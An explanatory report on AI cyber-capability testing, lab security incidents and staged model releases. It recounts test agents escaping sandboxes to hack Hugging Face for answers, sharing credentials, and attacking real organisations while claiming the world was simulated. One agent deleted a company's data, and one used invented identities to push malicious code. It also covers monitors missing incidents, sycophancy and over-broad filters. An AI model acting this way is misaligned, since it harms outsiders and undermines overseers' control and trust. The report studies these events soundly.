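Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

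AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

### What an unsuccessful attack proves

If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, testers know that it can. If it fails, they have to work out why, because a lack of ability is only one possible explanation.

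A model may fail a test by chance. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker can keep trying for longer than a tester. At Mythos Preview's success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

The model may also have got stuck on something unimportant. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that the failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The April version may really have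 been unable to complete Cooling Tower, but within weeks that result no longer applied to the latest version of Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic hadn't announced a new model.

The largest measured source of error is the limit on how many tokens the model can use. Limits keep tests cheap and comparable, and AISI explains that they made little difference until recently because models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. Newer models keep making progress as they use more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases that estimate from about two hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

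The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is probably longer than any task the models had attempted. When AISI described these tasks in May, the longest took an expert 12 hours. AISI still uses the lower limit for some purposes because it makes models from different years comparable. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. Without a limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure.

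A fixed token limit distorts results most on long tasks. According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A test that stops too early therefore cuts off the long attacks that governments worry about most.

More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. This error is probably less of a risk for the triage supplier than for someone testing for cyberattacks.

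Users can also add things that testers didn't have, such as better software around the model or specialist data. They can run many copies and let them share what they find. Most tests score each run separately, so they can't measure what copies might achieve together. An accident at OpenAI gave some idea of this.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws: GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never planned to release. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they gained access on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

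They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the models first reached the internet. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it publicly. OpenAI connected its alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July.

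The company had missed earlier signs. On 26 May, agents in training runs reached the internet without permission, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed this and the messages that agents were leaving for each other. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cyber test that they decided didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, so OpenAI took the affected service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI took 54 days from 26 May to grasp how serious the problem was.

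OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two reasons why the agents went so far. First, many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Second, the agents misunderstood the grading. Most already had the correct flag, which they had obtained by cheating, but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so days of further attacks didn't raise their scores.

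Agents that were supposed to work alone divided up the work, shared credentials and continued from where others had stopped. OpenAI says they got well beyond what any one agent might have achieved. Its test would have recorded a score for each agent, although the danger came from their combined actions.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Within two days, the company had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing had noticed the intrusion.

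These models had an open internet connection, so unlike OpenAI's models, they didn't have to break out. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access.

In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs with internet access that the review had also missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including those from training runs, and found no other case as serious.

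| Model | What it reached | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company's credentials and user data, some of which it deleted | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that ran its malicious software, and a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
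| Internal research model | One company's application and accounts | Stopped when it realised that the target was real |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Most of the runs were presumably in sealed environments, so the rate among runs with an open connection must have been higher. Even at the overall rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect to see such events.

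On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so no model had escaped. But in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations in ways that nobody had authorised. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, about three days after the behaviour began, and found no evidence of real harm.

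Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs), and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol (out of 35 runs). These rates are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also worded some tasks wrongly, so they appeared to have no permitted solution.

### Whether the models knew

A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would in real use. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and tried to remove clues about where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This shows that an agent can work out where it is, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that the agent behaved differently as a result.

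The Anthropic incidents raise the opposite possibility, that a model treats the real world as a test. In July, Anthropic thought this largely explained the incidents, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what they wrote.

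To check, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed it to continue. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outsider would see its answers, so asking a model about its conduct may not produce a candid answer.

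The same method made the best-behaved model, the internal research model, look worse. It had stopped after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic cited in July as a cautiously hopeful sign. When researchers restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. If they believed this, the 30% rate overstates how often they would act this way against a real company. If the statement was an excuse, as it seems to have been for Mythos 5, the rate against a real company could be just as high. A simulation can't show which explanation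 is right, and repeating the experiment on a real company would be indefensible.

In a simulation AISI published in September, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The comparison between models is useful, but here too the rates of attempted attacks may not apply outside the test.

### Safer tests and realistic ones

Testers switch off a model's filters to find out what it can do without them. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in its first announcement, and Anthropic and AISI test in the same way. As a result, the most capable models run with the fewest safeguards when people know least about them. Containment then depends entirely on the isolation of the test environment, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on this single layer of defence.

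Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and has since restarted them under new rules. Under these rules, testers should block internet access by default and verify the block before every test. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. They should tell the model not to use the internet, whereas the old instructions only said that it had no access. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area. For its own tests, Anthropic has also built a system that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs.

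OpenAI isolated the research model, delayed some of its largest training runs, and is building more tightly isolated environments. It is also using much more computing power to monitor what its models write as they reason. AISI previously normally allowed internet access in cyber tests. It now requires a reason each time it allows access, and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

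These changes are sensible. The rule about solvable tasks takes little effort to follow and addresses a cause that OpenAI and AISI both identified. But some of the changes make the tests less realistic. A real attacker has the internet, so a model that fails without it might succeed with it. Testers can copy parts of the internet into a sealed environment, but the copy will give a capable model more clues that it is in a test. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic by controlling which sites a model can reach.

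Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents from its July report. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined how oversight might weaken as models improve. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

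### From test results to a risk rating

Developers use all this evidence to judge how dangerous their models are overall. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction. The models now score so highly on Anthropic's best tests that the results can no longer show which of two strong models is stronger.

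A developer can base a low risk rating on a model's limited abilities or on its good behaviour. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to make the case again for every stronger model, using tests that can understate what a model can do. A case based on good behaviour could last longer, but the evidence for it is weaker. Anthropic did not learn from its pre-release audits that a model would behave as badly as Mythos 5 did.

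## How does releasing a model in stages reveal risks?

Some failures appear only when large numbers of ordinary people use a model and do things that no tester thought to try. A staged deployment can catch these failures early, but only if the developer sets it up well.

### The parts of a staged deployment

The triage assistant's rollout would need five parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups | One emergency department, then five, then the region |
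| Measure | The share of confirmed heart attacks that the assistant puts in the two least urgent levels |
| Condition for moving on | At most 1%, over at least 500 heart attacks |
| Authority to stop | The senior nurse on duty can switch the assistant off without asking the supplier |
| Rollback | Staff return to the previous version, or sort patients by hand |

If a hospital group extends an AI assistant to one more department each month regardless of its error rate, the release is slow but not staged, because no step depends on passing a safety check. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring and incident response separately from staged deployment, but a staged deployment needs both. Without monitoring, starting with a small group limits the damage, but the developer learns very little.

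Rollback also depends on the hospital keeping enough triage nurses to take over.

Software companies often automate the decision to stop a rollout. In a canary release, a program withdraws the new version from its first users if certain measurements get worse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, suggests triggers such as an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern in the tools an agent uses. An automatic trigger can act within minutes, but it only catches problems that somebody thought to measure.

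### Staging by users, features or model size

A developer that stages a release by users gives the same system to larger and larger groups. This tests the complete product, but the early results are only useful if later users behave like the early ones.

Staging by features means releasing a limited version and adding to it. The triage assistant might only write summaries at first, and start proposing urgency levels six months later. This limits what can go wrong early, but two features that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

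A developer can also release a small, weak model before a larger one. This gives people time to prepare, but experience with the small model won't reveal a danger that only the larger one poses.

The form of access matters too. Irene Solaiman, who worked on OpenAI's first staged release, describes six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from a fully closed system, through one that people use on the developer's servers, to one that anybody can download and inspect. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, uses the term "structured access" for arrangements in which people can use a model but don't get a copy of it. The developer can then see how people use the model and cut off access if necessary.

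### How many uses it takes to see a failure

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 uses. The formula from the hospital's trial, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the chance that *n* uses include at least one such answer.

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Highest plausible rate if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% | 1 in 330,000 |

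The last column uses the rule of thumb that after *n* uses without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. This bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean uses in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A developer that sees no failures in 10,000 test runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a model used a billion times a day would still give about 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

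The same rule shows why the size of each step matters. If *n* uses produce no failures and the next stage has ten times as many uses, the developer should expect at most about 30 failures in that stage (10*n* × 3/*n*). If the developer goes straight from 10,000 clean test runs to a billion uses a day, the limit is about 300,000 failures on the first day.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Early users are rarely typical. A company that starts with software engineers it trusts will learn little about how a lonely 15-year-old uses the model, and it will try to keep out people who plan to misuse the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose early users who cover a wider range of uses. Because the board would decide who gets access, outside auditors would also have less reason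 to fear losing it if they published unflattering results.

Many failures go unnoticed, because someone who gets confident but wrong medical advice usually has no reason to complain. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses and people report only one in 100 of those answers, the developer receives an average of one report per 10 million uses. A million uses then have only a 10% chance of producing any reports.

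Some harms also depend on time more than on the number of uses. A million people using a chatbot for one day produce as much data as 1,000 people using it daily for nearly three years, but only the longer trial could show whether people gradually stop seeing their friends.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers may be able to learn more from a small test. Most tests record only whether an answer was bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how likely each question was to produce a bad answer, even if it hadn't done so yet. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows.

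For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Using this method, the developer assumes that it falls by another quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold, to 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.7 for 100,000. After testing only 1,000 questions, the developer can therefore estimate that the riskiest of 100,000 would have about a 1 in 50 chance of producing a bad answer.

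The researchers tested this on Claude models, using questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a broader set of tests on the riskiest question, 72% were that close. These forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

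Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. They suggest taking realistic questions from past use or a small trial. This would help, but the forecast would then be only as representative as the people in the trial.

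### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company therefore released four versions over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

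Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse seemed to have little technical skill. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

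OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories from each version and showed them to people. About 66% found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picked stories found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the two middle ones, which suggested that the final release would be a fairly small step.

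OpenAI's tests showed that text from larger models was harder to detect. A simple program correctly classified 88% of samples when the smallest model had written the fake ones, but only 74% when the largest had. A better detector reached about 95%, and OpenAI published it with the full model.

Much of this evidence didn't require a public release, because OpenAI and its partners could test the larger models privately. The public releases mostly showed how people used the smaller models, including to complete computer code and correct grammar. The lack of visible misuse was only partly reassuring, because if only the largest model wrote well enough to be worth misusing, nobody would have learned this from releasing the other three.

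The delay also depended on what other people did. In August 2019, a group at Brown University published a similar model to show that it was possible, about three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI hadn't known how quickly others would catch up and mostly couldn't find out how far they had got.

### The GPT-4o update

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

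OpenAI first ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked its answers on dangerous subjects, and had experts talk to it. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with other people's. The automated tests looked good. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users liked it.

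OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled people's anger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it wrote.

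OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback couldn't undo the effects of any advice that people had already followed.

A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because the A/B test measured whether people liked the model's answers, and people often like flattery. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had made the problem worse by starting to train the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then using the same kind of rating to help judge the result.

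The company also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. If so, releasing them one at a time might not have revealed the problem until the last release.

A slower rollout probably would have helped. The problem became clear within about three days of the start, but by then everyone had the update. If OpenAI had kept the update to 5% of users for a week, about 25 million people would have tried it, which should have been enough to produce the same complaints.

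OpenAI already knew about this risk. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its guide to model behavior, had a section on avoiding sycophancy. But OpenAI did not require updates to pass a test for it before launch.

It has since said it will add one and block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates earlier. Volunteers may be unusually keen on AI, but they can at least explain what bothers them, unlike users who only click thumbs-down.

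### California's permits for driverless cars

OpenAI could overrule testers who had doubts, but a driverless car company in California needs a permit to move to the next stage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

California's DMV adopted its current rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) puts the minimum for each testing stage at 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies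 to report each month every system failure that made the safety driver take over.

To deploy its cars, a company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires new approval before the company adds an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, changes its operating hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For ordinary cars, each application to expand normally requires at least 25,000 test miles.

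Waymo's expansion, described in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), shows how the stages work in practice, although its DMV approvals came before the current rules.

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
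| More of the Peninsula, and San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, with a new vehicle | November 2025 | August 2026 |

Before the latest approval, the CPUC asked Waymo for more information on how it stops children from riding alone and protects passengers when the service breaks down. San Diego's public transport operator objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. CPUC staff rejected the objection because road safety is the DMV's responsibility, and they could only check whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules. Splitting the decision meant that two agencies checked Waymo, but an objector could easily go to the wrong agency.

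The required 50,000 miles are too few to establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles people drive. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a death, the 3/*n* rule implies only that its death rate is probably below one per 17,000 miles. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do at least as well as people. All companies with California testing permits together drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The minimum distance screens out cars that fail often, but most of the evidence on deaths has to come from cars already in service.

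The state's power to intervene later therefore matters. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, the area they cover or the hours they run, or require a person in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can suspend a permit immediately. California used this power in 2023 against Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists a Cruise permit as suspended.

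Companies can update the driving software without fresh approval, unless the update also changes something that requires it, such as where the car can go. This lets them fix faults quickly, but a car can also keep its permit after an update that makes it drive worse. The same gap in the rules would be serious for other kinds of AI. Under similar rules for hospitals, the triage supplier would need permission to add a sixth emergency department but not to replace the model in the first five.

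### Why an open-weight release can't be undone

California can order a car off the road, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They can copy it, share it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer also can't monitor what they do with it on their own computers. GPT-2 was an open-weight model, so OpenAI couldn't undo any of its four releases. If the 355-million-parameter version had caused serious harm, OpenAI could only have held back the two larger ones.

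Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay that step by first letting people use the model on the developer's own servers. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which generates images, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the first release. Sharing a model with outside researchers also risks a leak, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that each additional partner increases that risk.

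A trial on the developer's servers also won't show everything people can do by retraining the model, though researchers can test some of this in advance. For the GPT-2 project, a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model on four collections of extremist writing. The model quickly picked up the ideology in each, and an existing detector was then much worse at recognising its text. Developers need tests like this before they publish the weights, because afterwards they can only warn people about what they find.

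### Whether good testing makes staging unnecessary

Some people argue that a careful developer doesn't need staged deployment. If the developer reliably tests for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, builds safeguards that withstand attacks and catches misuse through monitoring, a gradual release would reveal few further risks. They add that most new models are only slightly better than the previous ones, so a slow rollout would delay useful improvements without making people much safer.

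This is a good argument about dangers the developer already knows how to test for. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer shouldn't need a trial with real users to confirm it. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks, and that relying on such cases may create a false sense of safety. The GPT-4o update is a good example, because OpenAI expected the changes to be fairly subtle and thought it had tested them well.

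No developer has yet shown that it meets all the conditions in the argument. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's monitoring took 11 days to raise an alert. Not all new models are small improvements, and in 2026 companies limited some of their strongest models to vetted users.

Better tests and monitoring would justify shorter stages. But developers would still need people to read complaints and talk to users, because measurements chosen beforehand may not detect a failure that nobody predicted.

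## How have AI companies staged the release of their strongest models?

AI companies let their own staff use a frontier model first, before any customer gets access. Outsiders can see very little of this stage, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had spent several weeks using Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws by the time it announced the model in April 2026.

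### Use inside the company

Staff may let an unreleased model work on the company's code and research computers, because it saves them the most time there. A model that behaves badly there could damage those systems, introduce a fault into its successor, or reach the outside world. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a safety check done only at release would have missed it.

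Internal deployment is also the easiest stage to reverse, since the company knows every user and can switch the model off. But someone has to notice a problem first, and OpenAI was slow to notice one in the Hugging Face case.

Companies have some checks for this stage, including OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models in development and Anthropic's behaviour tests and risk reports. But outside review of those reports can come late. For example, METR's review of the research risks from Anthropic's July models appeared in November.

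On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

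OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal models. A company that never releases a model avoids misuse by customers, but it still faces risks to its own systems and loses feedback from outside users. It could also use the model to build a stronger one that nobody outside the company would see either.

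### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Its early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Someone who finds a flaw like this can repair it or use it to attack. Anthropic therefore created a programme called Project Glasswing to offer the model first to organisations that maintain important software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

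| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, which blocks risky requests |
| 9 June | Glasswing members | Mythos 5, with some of those blocks removed |
| 21 August | Business customers | Results of Mythos 5 scans, but not the model |
| 6 October | Security teams that pass vetting | Three levels of access, with models including Mythos 5.1 |

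Anthropic at first required partners in the programme to keep their findings within it. In May, it let them share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public (Quartz, 2026). This was an important correction, because a flaw in one partner's software may also exist in the software of a company outside the programme.

The June expansion added power, water, health care and communications organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer "have yet to develop". It released Fable 5 to the public seven days later.

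Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it released Claude Fable 5 with ones that were strong but imprecise. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the filters that trigger this switch to block too much. They stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions, and they blocked some legitimate security work.

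Still, anyone who read the 2 June statement would have expected a longer wait. Anthropic's announcements also gave no measurable condition for moving from one step to the next, such as a maximum share of attacks that could get past the filters. Glasswing was therefore staged more loosely than the triage assistant, for which the hospitals agree on a limit beforehand.

A US government order soon forced Anthropic to suspend both models. Harvey (2026) reported in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* that Fable 5 was back by 2 July with new guardrails.

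In August, Anthropic found a way to widen access to Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to the model. A company runs a scanning tool on its own code, and the tool uses Mythos 5 to list flaws and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because the customer can't ask the model to write an attack. But a list of flaws alone helps an attacker, so the arrangement depends on people scanning only their own code.

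Anthropic has kept releasing stronger versions of Mythos. In November it launched Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws and tried to escape from controlled tests less often, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

Glasswing revealed far more about the world's software than about Mythos Preview. The partners were vetted defenders, so their experience couldn't show what criminals would do with the model. Anthropic planned to test its new filters first on a weaker model, where a failure would do less damage. The most worrying behaviour of Mythos 5, its attacks on real organisations, came to light through Anthropic's and AISI's records of their own tests.

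### How many flaws were repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that after about a month, the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The 10,000 total is hard to judge because Anthropic didn't report how many of those flaws the partners had repaired.

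Information on open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, is much better. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which now covers all Claude models.

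| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The first row is the least informative because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Of the flaws that maintainers heard about, the share patched rose from 6% to 12%. Over the same period, the share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, which suggests they were struggling to keep up. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May.

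Critics cite a lower number of repairs. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counts only 217 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault (2026) brought that figure to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one, while the 629 comes from the dashboard on the same site. Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain the difference.

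The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck itself has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and developers usually publish a flaw once they have a repair. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 repairs in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421. Since then the dashboard has added 208 and the ledger only 15, so the ledger seems to be missing many repairs. Even so, Anthropic should reconcile the two, because people can't judge the programme from a total that its own records don't support.

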